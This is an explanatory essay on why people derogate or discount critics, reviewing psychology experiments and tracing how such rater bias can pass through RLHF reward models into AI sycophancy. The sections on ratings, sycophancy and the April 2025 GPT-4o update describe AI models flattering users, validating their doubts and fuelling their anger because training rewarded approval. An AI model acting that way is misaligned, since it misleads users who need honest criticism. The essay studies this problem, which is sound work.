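# Derogating and discounting the source of unfavourable evaluations

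## Evaluations, their sources and the ratings that train AI models

Source derogation is lowering one's opinion of a person's competence, fairness or character because they gave an unfavourable evaluation. In an invented example, a writer shows the same essay to two readers, Ruth and Daniel, whose judgment she has always rated equally. Ruth calls the essay clear and original. Daniel says that it repeats itself and that its main example does not support its conclusion. When a magazine asks the writer which of them would make the better judge for an essay prize, she names Ruth. She may have a good reason, since Daniel may have misread a page, but she may also be rewarding Ruth for liking her work.

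Ruth and Daniel are the *sources*, the people who give an evaluation. A source can also be a system, such as a chatbot. The writer is the *target*, the person whose work, conduct or views the source evaluates. *Valence* is the direction of the evaluation, favourable from Ruth and unfavourable from Daniel. A colleague who reads the essay and both sets of comments but had no part in writing the essay is an *observer*. The colleague is useful for comparison because they have read the same comments and have nothing at stake. If the colleague thinks Daniel is as good a judge as Ruth and the writer does not, then being the target has made some difference. The reason may be vanity, but it may also be that the writer knows things about the essay that the colleague does not.

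The writer might rate Ruth above Daniel because she marked Daniel down, or because she marked Ruth up out of gratitude. Distinguishing these explanations requires a third reader who gave a lukewarm verdict, or a record of what the writer thought of Daniel before he spoke.

### How people explain a bad verdict

The writer's choice depends on why the writer thinks Daniel disliked the essay. Psychologists call assigning causes to events *attribution*. They distinguish internal causes, such as a person's own ability and effort, from external ones, such as luck, circumstances and other people's actions. The writer can attribute Daniel's verdict to a weak essay, which is an internal cause, or to Daniel's haste, taste or envy, which are external.

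People tend to credit success to themselves and blame failure on outside causes, a pattern known as the *self-serving bias*. *Exploring Causes of the Self-serving Bias* (Shepperd, Malone and Sweeny, 2008) gives the examples of workers who attribute a promotion to hard work and skill but a refused promotion to an unfair boss, and of a student who blames a poor grade on the test or the teacher because she would otherwise have to stop thinking of herself as smart. The boss and the teacher are both sources in the sense above, so the bias can lead directly to derogation, since a worker who explains the refusal by unfairness is judging the boss to be unfair. The bias can also occur without a critic, as when a driver blames an accident on the weather.

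The bias is large. Mezulis, Abramson and colleagues (2004), in *Is There a Universal Positivity Bias in Attributions?*, pooled 266 studies and found that people's explanations of good events differed from their explanations of bad ones by an average of 0.96 standard deviations. The difference was 1.05 in samples from the United States, 0.30 in Asian samples and 0.21 among people with depression. These figures cover explanations of good and bad events in general. They do not measure how far a person will discount a particular critic, which requires separate experiments.

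People can explain things this way to protect themselves or through ordinary reasoning. Shepperd and his co-authors review both sorts of account. In motivational accounts, taking credit and refusing blame protects a person's sense of worth and makes a better impression on others. In cognitive accounts, people mostly expect to succeed, and they look hard for a cause only when the result surprises them. Suppose the writer expected praise because she had worked on the essay for weeks and her earlier essays had gone down well. When Daniel criticises it, those facts make her doubt that the essay is weak, so she looks for the cause in Daniel. She need not feel hurt for this to happen. Shepperd and colleagues think the two kinds of process usually work together, and they regard the old debate over which is responsible as a false choice.

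A related habit is *discounting*, or giving an evaluation less weight because something other than one's performance could explain it. If the writer knows that Daniel detests the politics of her essay, she can discount his verdict and still think he is a good judge of essays on other subjects.

### Expertise and trustworthiness

When the writer thinks less of Daniel, she may doubt his expertise or his trustworthiness. Researchers usually divide a source's credibility into these two parts, where *expertise* is the ability to reach and state correct judgments and *trustworthiness* is the readiness to state them honestly. She doubts his expertise if she thinks "Daniel has no ear for prose", and his trustworthiness if she thinks "Daniel is getting back at me for last year". The distinction will matter for AI systems because a user can easily think a chatbot is ignorant but will find it harder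 to accuse it of holding a grudge.

Much of the research on credibility treats it as a cause of persuasion. In a classic experiment, *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951), Hovland and Weiss gave Yale students identical articles attributed to trusted or distrusted authors and publications. The net share of cases in which students moved towards the article's position was 23.0% when the source was trusted and 6.6% when it was distrusted. Later studies mostly found that credible sources persuade better, although *The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* (2004), a review of five decades of evidence, also describes conditions in which high credibility makes a source less persuasive.

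Source derogation works in the opposite direction, with the verdict shaping how its target judges the source. Hovland and Weiss's results contain a trace of this. When an article carried a trusted name, 78% of the students who already agreed with its position called the author fair, compared with 58% of those who disagreed or had no view. The articles, on subjects such as the steel shortage and the future of cinemas, did not evaluate the students, and the researchers did not assign the students' opinions at random. Still, the result suggests that disagreement alone may reduce a source's credibility. Most criticism of a person's work also involves disagreement, so a study must account for that to isolate the effect of *being criticised*.

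### From ratings to a changed model

Chatbots now give people the kind of feedback that Ruth and Daniel gave, and people rate the chatbots. Unlike the writer's opinion of Daniel, these ratings have further consequences, because developers use them to alter the model, the trained program that produces a chatbot's answers. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) describes stage by stage in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

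Developers start with a model that can already hold a conversation and follow instructions. They show people its responses and record which ones those people prefer. Usually, a person sees two responses to the same request and marks which is better and by how much. Many chatbots also have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The resulting records are called *preference data*. The better of two responses may still be incorrect.

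People cannot rate the enormous number of responses that training requires, so developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict how highly people would rate a response. It gives each response a single number as a score, and developers adjust it until the responses people preferred score higher than the ones they rejected. In the last stage, the chatbot's model produces many responses, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely.

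The writer might ask a chatbot for comments on her essay, see two responses, one much like Ruth's and one much like Daniel's, and prefer the praise. One such choice has little effect. But if thousands of writers prefer praise more often than their essays deserve, the reward model will learn to score praise highly for everyone, including people whose essays are bad. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse this in two stages in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. A bias in the raters' preferences first passes into the reward, and optimisation against that reward then amplifies it. On their account, the bias has to come from the raters, since optimisation does not create it.

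It matters who gives the ratings that train AI models. According to Lambert, professional workforces now produce the preference data for the most popular models, while many applications also collect preferences from users during everyday use. A professional who compares two comments on a stranger's essay is an observer, whereas a writer who presses thumbs-down under a comment on her own essay is a target. If only targets derogate their critics, this bias could affect the writer's ratings but not the professional's. Lambert mentions the question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, of whether someone other than the person who writes a request should rate the answers, to avoid sycophancy. Separating the two roles makes a conversation of several turns hard to run, because someone else must choose each reply.

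Human ratings are also only one source of the feedback used in training. AI models now supply some of the preference judgments, though developers do not publish the proportion. In mathematics and programming, developers can often reward a model for answers that pass an automatic check, but no such check exists for the quality of an essay.

### Sycophancy

*Sycophancy*, applied to AI, is a system's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users more than is warranted. The word has an older meaning. Most of the dictionary definitions that Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) collected in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* describe a person who insincerely flatters the powerful to gain something. Researchers who apply the word to AI generally drop the motive and look only at behaviour. For instance, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions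 and promotes dependence*, define it as excessive agreement or flattery.

Researchers define AI sycophancy in different ways, and Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, call it a fragmented construct. Shapira and colleagues use a narrow sense, in which a model affirms a user's stance even when doing so conflicts with accuracy or sound judgment. That covers a chatbot that confirms a mistaken calculation, but it fits praise for an essay less well, since "this essay is good" is seldom plainly true or false. The definition in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) suits criticism better. Under it, a response is sycophantic if affirming the user displaces independent judgment or proper correction, even if the response contains no factual error. This includes groundless praise and the omission of a needed correction. Politeness, warmth and honest agreement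 are not sycophantic by themselves.

To apply the phrase "beyond what is warranted", somebody has to decide how much praise is warranted. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) estimate how much praise a contribution deserves from its quality and from what one would expect of the person who made it. They then measure how much praise the model gave and count only the excess as sycophancy. Warm praise for adding five and five may suit a child but would be flattery if given to a mathematics professor. A chatbot's tone is therefore not enough to show that it is sycophantic. If a writer's essay really is clear and original, a chatbot that tells her so has done nothing wrong, and checking whether the essay is that good requires a judgment from someone other than the writer.

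### The argument in five steps

The fear that people's dislike of criticism will turn AI models into flatterers rests on a chain of claims:

1. People judge a source to be less competent or less fair after it criticises them.
2. The drop is larger than the evidence warrants.
3. People treat AI systems the same way.
4. The drop shows in the ratings that developers collect.
5. Training on those ratings makes models criticise less than they should.

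Experimenters can test the opening claim fairly directly by randomly assigning people to receive praise or criticism. The claim about excess is harder to test, because some drop in regard for a critic is reasonable. A writer with a dozen well-received essays has reason to question the judgment of a reader who finds the thirteenth hopeless. People doubt a thermometer that reads 40 degrees in a cold room for much the same reason, even though their pride isn't at stake.

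It is not obvious whether people discount criticism from an AI system more or less readily than criticism from a person. A writer cannot easily blame a chatbot's harsh verdict on rivalry, since the chatbot does not compete for prizes, but can easily dismiss the verdict because it came from "only a machine".

The claim about ratings concerns the *rating penalty for criticism*, which is the drop in a response's rating caused by its being critical of the rater, with its quality held equal. Where people choose between two responses, the penalty is a lower chance of being chosen. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, raise the general worry that a response may get a good rating because it agrees with the user, whatever its accuracy. Quality is difficult to hold equal because critical responses may also be longer, blunter or mistaken, and a rater who marks them down for those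 reasons is doing the job properly.

At least one real case bears on the effect of training. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, and such feedback can favour more agreeable responses. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The case makes the last step plausible but doesn't isolate it, because OpenAI changed several things at once and the behaviour it described went well beyond sparing users criticism, and included validating their doubts and fuelling their anger.

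The five claims do not all depend on one another. A user can dislike a critical response and rate it down without thinking the chatbot any less competent, so the penalty can exist without source derogation. The harm to models also does not require people to be unreasonable. A writer may have honest and sensible grounds to think her essay is good and still be wrong. If she marks down the chatbot that found the fault, her rating trains the reward model in the same way as one given out of wounded pride.

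## What counts as derogating or discounting a critic

When the writer names Ruth as the better judge for the essay prize, she may have decided that Daniel reads badly, or that he reads well but has a grudge, or she may just find him tiresome. An experimenter who recorded only her choice would have to count all three as the same response.

Source derogation requires that the writer's opinion of Daniel change. If she thought him careless before he read the essay and thinks him equally careless afterwards, she has not derogated him for his verdict. Discounting concerns only the weight she gives to what he said on one occasion.

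Derogating and discounting can each happen without the other. If Daniel has entered an essay for the same prize, the writer can discount his criticism because he is a rival and still think he is the best reader she knows. She can also derogate him while accepting his criticism. She might check the passages he complained about, find that he was right and cut them, but from then on tell her friends that he is petty.

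Experiments on praise make the same distinction. Kunstman, Fitzpatrick and Smith (2018), in *Poisoned Praise*, had students write about how their personality resembled a cheetah, an elephant or a monkey, and then showed them a warm response from a fictitious partner. Some students believed they were the partner's boss and controlled the rewards, while others believed they were a subordinate or an equal. To measure discounting, the researchers asked how much various causes had influenced the partner's response. They subtracted the score for causes within the student, such as creative ability, from the score for outside causes, such as the partner's wish to be liked. They measured opinions of the partner separately, with ratings of 17 traits.

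Among the 121 students in the analysis, bosses discounted the praise more than the others did. In a second experiment, some students received neutral feedback instead. Discounting led bosses to think worse of the partner when the feedback was praise, but not when it was neutral. A likely reason is that dismissing praise, unlike dismissing a neutral remark, amounts to accusing the partner of flattery.

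### Kelley's discounting principle

The term "discounting" comes from the social psychologist Harold Kelley's work on how people explain events of any kind. Kelley (1973), in *The processes of causal attribution*, held that a cause's role in producing an effect "is discounted if other plausible causes are also present" (quoted in DiVitto and McArthur, 1978). In the essay example, the effect is Daniel's bad verdict, and one plausible cause is a weak essay. His rivalry is another, so the writer should be less sure that the essay's weakness produced the verdict. The same reasoning applies to praise. If Ruth hopes to borrow the writer's holiday cottage, her kind words are weaker evidence that the essay is good.

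Kelley's wording specifies only the direction of discounting, not the amount. How far the writer should discount depends on how probable each cause was beforehand, how often a rival would condemn a good essay, and whether the causes tend to occur together. Drawing on a review by the psychologist John McClure, Major, Quinton and McCoy (2002) report in *Antecedents and Consequences of Attributions to Discrimination* that discounting is greatest when the presence of one cause makes the other less likely, moderate when the causes are independent, and low or absent when they tend to occur together.

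If Daniel attacks only writers whose talent he envies, signs of envy are evidence that the essay is good, and the writer should heavily discount his criticism. If he has grown hostile because she keeps sending him careless drafts, his hostility gives her little reason to discount it, since it is evidence that this draft is careless too. A critic may also be prejudiced against the writer and still be right about the essay.

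Researchers have since used "discounting" more loosely. Casad and Bryant (2016), in *Addressing Stereotype Threat is Critical to Diversity and Inclusion in Organizational Psychology*, apply it to employees who dismiss feedback as an invalid measure of their potential, for instance because they distrust an intelligence test. Crandall, Tsang and colleagues (2000), in *Group identity-based self-protective strategies*, measured discounting by asking people how valid and fair their feedback was and how well their performance reflected their skills. Someone could answer "not valid at all" simply because they disagreed with the feedback, without having another cause for it in mind, so a high score on such a scale is compatible with the reasoning Kelley described but does not establish it.

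### Other responses to criticism

The writer can also respond to Daniel in ways that leave her opinion of him, and the weight of his word, largely alone.

| Response | What the writer might think | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Source derogation | "Daniel is a worse reader than I thought." | Her opinion of Daniel |
| Discounting | "A rival would say that whatever I wrote." | The weight she gives his verdict |
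| Disputing the verdict | "My example does support the conclusion." | Nothing yet; she disagrees on the merits |
| Blaming the task or luck | "Nobody could write that essay in two days." | Her explanation of the essay's faults |
| Devaluing the skill | "Essays don't matter in my line of work." | The importance she gives to essay writing |
| Disliking the critic | "I don't enjoy his company." | Her feelings about Daniel |
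| Avoiding feedback | "I won't show him the next draft." | What she does next time |

Blaming the task resembles discounting because both cite an outside cause, but it explains the poor work rather than the critic's verdict. A writer who blames a two-day deadline accepts that her essay is weak. If she blames Daniel's rivalry instead, she leaves open whether it is weak.

In one experiment, Crandall and colleagues gave people an excuse for a bad evaluation that did not fault the critic. They had 81 male students eat either a clove of raw garlic or a mint, and then talk briefly, from 18 inches away, with a woman who was working for the experimenters. Each man then read ratings of himself, supposedly hers, that were very good, middling or very bad. A man who had eaten garlic could blame it for a bad rating without thinking the woman was unfair or a poor judge of men. The men discounted bad ratings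 much more than good ones. The garlic eaters also discounted more than the mint eaters, and this difference did not detectably depend on which ratings they had received.

Disputing a verdict can lead to derogation, since a reader who makes enough mistakes is a bad reader. A writer who says that Daniel misread page four is only disagreeing with him, but she begins to derogate him when she concludes that he generally misreads.

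Devaluing does not require any view of the critic. Crandall and colleagues describe a study in which Native American and European American participants both devalued a test more after negative feedback than after positive feedback. People can also avoid feedback from a critic they respect. According to Casad and Bryant, employees from minority groups may avoid direct feedback to protect their standing, and look for indirect cues about their performance instead. An employee may do that because she expects her manager's judgment to be accurate.

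### Competence, impartiality, sincerity and warmth

People can think less of a critic's competence, impartiality, sincerity or warmth, and the usual division of credibility into expertise and trustworthiness is too coarse to separate these. *Competence* is the ability to tell a good essay from a bad one. *Impartiality* is judging the essay on its merits, whoever wrote it and whatever the critic stands to gain. *Sincerity* is saying what one believes. *Warmth* is goodwill towards the writer.

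Impartiality and sincerity are both parts of trustworthiness, but a critic can have one without the other. A man who believes that women cannot argue may sincerely report that a woman's argument is poor. A flatterer may have judged an essay impartially in private and then said something else. The target of a criticism can also doubt the critic's competence because of something outside the exchange, such as a stereotype about the critic's group.

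Seeing the critic as less warm is the weakest sign of derogation. Harsh words are evidence that the speaker is unkind, and an observer might well draw the same conclusion. The writer can also find Daniel cold and still trust his judgment completely.

Researchers who average such judgments lose this information. Kunstman and colleagues included "competent" and "genuine" in an index of positive traits, and "jealous" and "fake" in an index of negative traits. In their first experiment, power had no detectable effect on the positive index. Its overall effect on the negative index was not statistically significant (p = .077), although bosses ascribed more negative traits to the partner than subordinates did. Neither index can show whether a boss doubted the partner's sincerity in particular.

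### When the critic may really be prejudiced

Members of groups that face prejudice often cannot tell whether criticism reflects their work or the critic's view of their group. Psychologists call this *attributional ambiguity*. Major and colleagues give the example of a woman who is turned down for a job and wonders whether she interviewed badly or the interviewer looks down on women. If he does, she is right to discount his verdict, and a low opinion of his fairness is accurate.

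A woman who receives an unfavourable evaluation from an interviewer may overlook real prejudice or see prejudice where there is none. Major and colleagues note that there are few objective standards for telling which has happened. A researcher who hears her blame the interviewer therefore cannot conclude from this alone that she is protecting her pride.

People can also attribute a bad evaluation to their group membership without accusing the critic. Major and colleagues define blaming discrimination as judging both that the treatment depended on group membership and that it was unjust. They describe a study of overweight women whom a man had rejected as a partner. The women attributed the rejection to their weight but did not call the man prejudiced. According to Crandall and colleagues, the rejected women in this study also felt worse and had lower self-esteem, so having an explanation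 other than one's personality does not always make rejection less painful.

In *Social Stigma*, Crocker, Voelkl and colleagues (1991) ran two experiments to test whether blaming prejudice protects people who receive criticism. In the first, which involved 59 women, some received negative feedback from a man who had already expressed sexist attitudes, and others from a man who had not. The first group were more likely to blame the man's prejudice and reported a less depressed mood. Because they had learned of his attitudes before he criticised them, they had reason to doubt his fairness whatever he said about them. The result is good evidence of discounting, but it does not show that criticism lowered their opinion of him.

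The second experiment left the critic's motives uncertain. A White evaluator gave feedback to 38 Black and 45 White students, and either could or could not see the student. Black students attributed the feedback to prejudice more when the evaluator could see them, whether it was praise or criticism. That fits Kelley's principle, because an evaluator who cannot see a student has less chance to react to the student's race. Compared with White students, Black students also attributed criticism to prejudice more than they did praise. This could be self-protection, but it could equally be sound reasoning, since prejudice leads people to criticise more often than to praise.

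Crocker and colleagues concluded that being seen by the evaluator protected Black students' self-esteem from criticism but lowered it after praise. The evidence for protection is weaker than this suggests. Major and colleagues report that after criticism, self-esteem rose by an average of 0.06 points among the Black students the evaluator could see and fell by an average of 0.47 among those he could not, but this difference was not statistically significant.

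A later experiment by Major and two colleagues compared blaming a critic with blaming oneself more directly. Women imagined that a professor had refused them a place on a course. They expected to feel more discouraged and depressed if he thought them stupid than if he was sexist or a "jerk" who refused everybody. Blaming the critic seems to hurt less than accepting a low opinion of one's ability, at least when the rejection is imagined.

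People also discount praise. In a 1984 experiment that Crandall and colleagues summarise, Major, Carrington and Carnevale had physically attractive women receive praise for an essay from a man whom the researchers described as single and looking for a partner. The women discounted the praise more when he could see them, because he might have had another reason to give it. This is hard to explain if people discount evaluations only to feel better about themselves.

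Harding and Dietrich (1995), in *Self-protective attributions in stigmatized individuals*, asked whether people outside stigmatised groups protect themselves in the same way. They measured 67 students' self-esteem before and after feedback from a prejudiced or an unprejudiced evaluator. Among students from non-stigmatised groups, self-esteem rose if the evaluator was prejudiced and fell if the evaluator was unprejudiced. Among stigmatised students, it did not change detectably. Harding and Dietrich took this to mean that the stigmatised students had blamed the evaluator's prejudice and so had no need to raise their self-esteem. But their self-esteem would also have stayed the same if the feedback had not affected them, and the experiment did not compare criticism with praise.

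Other studies provide more direct evidence about non-stigmatised people. Crandall and colleagues report that both African American and European American participants "vigorously discounted" negative feedback on an essay. In their own experiment, White students each believed that a partner had been told the student was either White or Black, and those who were criticised attributed the criticism partly to racism.

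It is less clear whether stigmatised people blame prejudice more readily than others for the same event. In one study that Major and colleagues review, the researchers told men and women that half the judges discriminated against their sex. Women blamed discrimination for a poor grade much more than men did (average ratings of 6.46 and 3.00). Four other studies found no overall difference between higher-status and lower-status groups. A 1998 paper reported that higher-status groups blamed discrimination more, but its first author retracted it because of serious questions about the data.

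Casad and Bryant call discounting potentially "adaptive, reasonable, and justified" for people who have grounds to expect bias, but warn that it can deprive employees of useful feedback. They cite a study in which African American students were less likely to revise their essays after White professors' comments if the researchers had led them to believe that White students received milder criticism. The students had evidence of a double standard, but the comments may still have been useful. *The Ups and Downs of Attributional Ambiguity* (2004) reports the related finding that Black students who were especially prone to expect and be affected by stereotypes were worse than other participants at estimating which of their answers on a verbal test were right.

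### What a clean test needs

Most of these experiments vary the critic's apparent motive. To find out whether criticism itself lowers people's opinion of a critic, an experimenter has to keep the critic the same and vary the evaluation.

The favourable and unfavourable versions of the evaluation should differ only in valence, so that neither is longer or ruder than the other. One writer might read "The argument is easy to follow, and the main example supports it", and another "The argument is hard to follow, and the main example undermines it".

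The experimenter should decide at random who gets which version. Otherwise weak writers would receive most of the criticism, and they may differ from strong writers in how well they judge readers. But random assignment also means that some good essays will receive bad verdicts, and their authors will be right to think less of the reader. A lower rating after randomly assigned criticism therefore shows that the criticism caused the drop, but not that the drop was unreasonable.

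In one set of questions, participants should judge whether the verdict was accurate and what else could explain it. In another, they should separately rate the source's competence, impartiality, sincerity and warmth. Rating the source before the verdict as well lets researchers see any change. Crandall and colleagues collected these earlier ratings in the garlic experiment, where each man judged the woman's social skill and other qualities before he saw her ratings of him.

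The last requirement is a comparison with observers who read the same essay and the same verdict. Suppose that targets rate the reader's competence at 7 out of 10 after praise and 5 after criticism, while observers give 6.5 and 6. Criticism lowers the rating by 2 points among targets and 0.5 among observers, so being the target accounts for the other 1.5. The experimenter can reduce the part of this difference that comes from the writer's private knowledge of the essay by giving observers the writer's notes and earlier drafts.

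## Experiments on how people judge those who criticise them

When managers recall feedback they received at work, they rate people who criticised them as less qualified than people who praised them. *The future of feedback* (Gnepp, Klayman and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 419 middle and upper managers on executive MBA courses in Chicago, Barcelona and Singapore. The researchers randomly assigned each manager to describe one recent incident at work in which the manager had given or received either positive or negative feedback. The manager then stated, as a percentage, how accurate the feedback was, and rated from 0 to 10 how qualified its giver had been.

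The researchers left out 37 managers who wrote about the wrong kind of incident, such as a conversation with a relative. Of the remaining 382, 91 recalled receiving positive feedback and 103 recalled receiving negative feedback. Those who recalled negative feedback rated it as less accurate (t = 7.50) and the person who gave it as less qualified (t = 5.25). A t-value is a difference divided by the uncertainty in it, and values above about 2 seldom arise by chance. With groups of this size, these t-values correspond to gaps of about 1.08 standard deviations for accuracy and 0.76 for qualifications. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.76 means that a randomly chosen praised manager would rate the giver higher than a randomly chosen criticised manager would about 70% of the time.

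The managers also divided responsibility for the incident among ability, effort, the nature of the task and luck. Those who recalled receiving criticism put most of the blame on the task and bad luck, while the other three groups mostly cited ability and effort. When the researchers discussed the results with one group, a manager defended this pattern by saying they were the best there is, so a bad outcome "probably wasn't our fault".

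Managers thought their feedback was accurate and that they were well qualified to give it, whether it was positive or negative. They are a poor substitute for neutral observers because they had their own judgment to defend. People also tend to overlook circumstances when they explain someone else's behaviour (the correspondence bias). So when a manager blames an employee who blames the workload, either may be wrong.

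The main weakness of the survey is that every manager described a different incident. Managers were randomly assigned to recall either praise or criticism, but this did not ensure that the praise and criticism came from similar people. Gnepp and colleagues point out that managers asked to remember criticism may have picked cases in which they were not to blame. The critics may also have actually been less qualified. If a manager's praise comes mostly from a boss who knows the work, and the criticism from a customer who saw one bad afternoon, an honest manager will rate the critics lower.

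### Role-played performance reviews

Gnepp and colleagues had 380 executives and MBA students in Australia act out a performance review in pairs. One person played Taylor Devani, a district manager hoping for promotion, and the other played Taylor's new boss, Chris Sinopoli. Both spent 15 minutes reading the same personnel file so that they would have the same facts. It recorded award-winning sales and many new customers, but also poor customer satisfaction, falling customer retention and high staff turnover. Some of Taylor's staff had complained of "moody, tyrannical, and obsessive" behaviour.

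The pairs then talked for 20 minutes. Chris, the boss, was instructed to concentrate on Taylor's weaknesses, because in pilot runs people playing the boss had tended to avoid them altogether.

In 117 of the pairs, both people explained Taylor's successes and failures before and after the conversation. Beforehand, the two sides differed only slightly over how far Taylor's own abilities and efforts were responsible. Afterwards, the people playing Taylor gave Taylor more credit for the successes and less blame for the failures than they had before. The people playing Chris hardly changed their explanations, so the two sides disagreed more after the conversation.

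The Taylors and the Chrises disagreed much less about how good the work had been. The Taylors rated it slightly higher than the Chrises did (5.13 and 4.91 out of 7), and this gap did not grow. The Chrises' average rating of how important the failures were even fell slightly, from 5.75 to 5.42.

Another 68 pairs answered questions only after the conversation and gave similar answers, so answering the same questions twice does not explain the results. But no pairs spent those 20 minutes apart, so people might have grown more protective of Taylor's record just from staying in the role of Taylor longer, even without hearing any criticism.

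In a further study with 81 pairs, the researchers added a page of guidelines explaining that the review was meant to improve performance. After the conversation, the two sides still disagreed, and by more than in the earlier role-play. The researchers did not ask for explanations before the conversation this time, so only the earlier role-play shows that disagreement grew.

The role-plays provide more evidence about disagreement than about derogation. After the conversation, each person playing Taylor rated the accuracy of the feedback and Chris's qualifications, and the researchers averaged the two ratings to measure acceptance. People who thought the feedback more favourable accepted it more. With the other predictors held constant, each standard deviation increase in perceived favourability was associated with an increase in acceptance of about 0.31 standard deviations in the first role-play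 and 0.28 in the second. People who differed more from Chris over the causes of Taylor's record accepted the feedback less.

These are correlations, because everyone worked from the same file of praise and criticism, and the researchers did not assign anyone to receive only one or the other. A person who disliked Chris early on may have heard the same remarks as harsher. The average also combines disputing an evaluation with derogating the person who gave it. A Taylor who thought "Chris knows the business but has got this wrong" could receive the same score as one who thought the comments were fair but Chris was too new to make them.

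Nobody in the role-plays was defending their own work. Gnepp and colleagues acknowledge that an employee with a real promotion at stake might resist criticism more fiercely than someone playing Taylor, but that an employee who wants to keep a job or stay on good terms with a boss might accept more of it. Wounded pride also may not explain why people made excuses for a fictional manager, since they may have been arguing the case they had been given.

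### Talking about next steps

In both role-plays, the best predictor of acceptance was how much the person playing Taylor thought the conversation had focused on the future. The researchers measured this by asking, for instance, whether the pair had spent much of the session thinking up next steps. When this *future focus* was one standard deviation higher, acceptance was about 0.41 higher in each study, and the intention to change was 0.70 higher in the first study and 0.55 higher in the second.

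Future focus also seemed to soften the effect of negative feedback. In a pooled analysis of the 198 people who had played Taylor and answered these questions, those who saw little or moderate future focus accepted the feedback less the more negative they thought it was. Those who saw the most future focus accepted it however negative they thought it was. This softening was statistically significant for the intention to change (p = .038) but fell just short for acceptance (p = .057).

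*Want to Motivate People?*, an article from Chicago Booth, the business school where one of the researchers works, uses the finding to advise managers to spend less time on the causes of past failures and more on working out solutions with the employee. The advice may be good, but the researchers did not assign any pair to talk about the future. The same person rated both the focus of the conversation and the quality of the feedback, so someone who had come to like Chris might have rated both highly. The two partners' ratings of future focus did agree to some extent (correlations of .42 and .30), which suggests that the conversations differed. Gnepp and colleagues call for randomised trials in workplaces.

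Studies of learning have more mixed results. Gjerde, Skinner and Padgett (2022), in *Importance of Goal and Feedback Orientation in Determining Feedback Effectiveness*, found that students' quiz scores improved more after future-oriented feedback than after past-oriented feedback. This was true of students who mainly wanted to learn, but those who mainly wanted to prove their ability gained more from past-oriented feedback. In the six experiments in *A memory advantage for past-oriented over future-oriented performance feedback* (2018), people remembered comments on past work better than advice about the future, contrary to the prediction being tested. A boss who talks only about next steps may therefore keep an employee's good opinion, but the employee may forget much of the advice.

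### Praise or criticism from a Black doctor

Jones, Hester and colleagues (1959) compared the targets of criticism with observers in an experiment reported in *Reactions to Unfavorable Personal Evaluations*. One member of each pair listened to someone criticise and belittle them while the other watched.

Forty years later, Sinclair and Kunda's *Reactions to a Black Professional Motivated Inhibition and Activation of Conflicting Stereotypes* (1999) used the comparison to study how people find reasons to think badly of a critic. Participants received praise or criticism from a Black man, who in some cases was a doctor. A Black doctor is subject to conflicting stereotypes, because many people associate doctors with competence while a racist stereotype portrays Black people as incompetent. Sinclair and Kunda expected people to use whichever stereotype supported the opinion they wanted to hold.

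They distinguished three things that can happen to a stereotype. People *activate* it when it comes readily to mind, *inhibit* it when they keep it out of mind, and *apply* it when they use it to judge someone. A person can activate a stereotype without applying it, for example by noticing the thought and rejecting it.

Participants criticised by a Black doctor inhibited the stereotype of doctors. Criticised participants also applied the stereotype of Black people and rated the evaluator as relatively incompetent. Praised participants, especially those high in prejudice, inhibited the stereotype of Black people. They also activated the stereotype of doctors if the man who praised them was a doctor. Observers who had nothing at stake showed none of these effects.

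On this account, people can discredit a critic without inventing anything. In the essay example, suppose the writer knows Daniel as both a professor of literature and a notorious pedant. She thinks of his professorship if he praises her essay and of his pedantry if he criticises it. She already believed both descriptions, so she can feel she is being realistic about him.

The strongest evidence comes from the observers, who were not being evaluated themselves. They did not shift between the stereotypes according to the verdict, so a bad verdict alone was not enough to make people think of the evaluator as incompetent. Sinclair and Kunda concluded that targets were protecting themselves. But targets also differ from observers in what they know about their own performance, so the comparison leaves open whether the effect needs a motive.

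Their account also predicts that criticising people lowers their opinion of the critic most when a stereotype that discredits the critic is available. If so, an average over all critics would hide large differences between them.

### Bad grades from women and men

Sinclair and Kunda then tested this prediction with women who evaluate others. *Gender Bias in Student Evaluations of Teaching*, by Hoorens, Dekkers and Deschrijver, describes the study, published in 2000, in which students rated their real courses shortly after learning their grades. Students gave lower ratings to professors who had given them bad grades. They rated male and female professors about equally after a good grade, but rated the women lower than the men after a bad one.

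Students with good and bad grades rated overlapping sets of courses, and male and female professors gave similar grades on average, so neither the choice of subject nor harsher marking by women explains the result. But the grades were not assigned at random, and a student who does badly in a course may have learned less from it and could have a fair complaint about the teaching.

Some accounts of this finding make it sound more specific than it was. The caption of Macmillan's textbook figure *Self-esteem Threat and Gender Bias* states that students with lower grades rate female instructors as "less competent" than male ones. But according to Hoorens and colleagues, the students gave general impressions, which might reflect dislike as much as doubt about competence.

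Hoorens and colleagues repeated the test with randomly assigned grades. They asked 568 first-year students in Belgium, most of them women, to imagine having taken a course in academic skills with a "Professor Demuynck". The researchers said they were trying out a new course evaluation form. The description varied only in the professor's gender and the student's grade, which was either 14 out of 20 (a distinction) or 6 (a clear fail). The students then rated their general impressions of the professor and the course from 0 to 10, and the researchers averaged the two ratings.

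Among the third of students who did nothing else before reading the description, the average rating was 6.87 after an imagined good grade and 5.32 after an imagined bad one. The bad grade lowered the rating by about 2.1 points if the professor was a woman and about 1.1 points if the professor was a man. Students who imagined a bad grade rated the woman 0.63 standard deviations below the man, while those who imagined a good grade rated the two about equally. The 2000 study found the same pattern in a different country, with about a third as many students.

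Some of this drop may have been reasonable. Students read that they had finished the paper on time and that the talk had gone well despite difficult questions. Those with the bad grade then learned that they had failed and that their work had shown little commitment. The criticism contradicted the story, whereas the praise fitted it, so a neutral reader might also have thought Professor Demuynck unfair. The experiment did not include neutral observers to test this. It also had no middling grade, so some of the difference may come from gratitude for a 14 rather than resentment of a 6.

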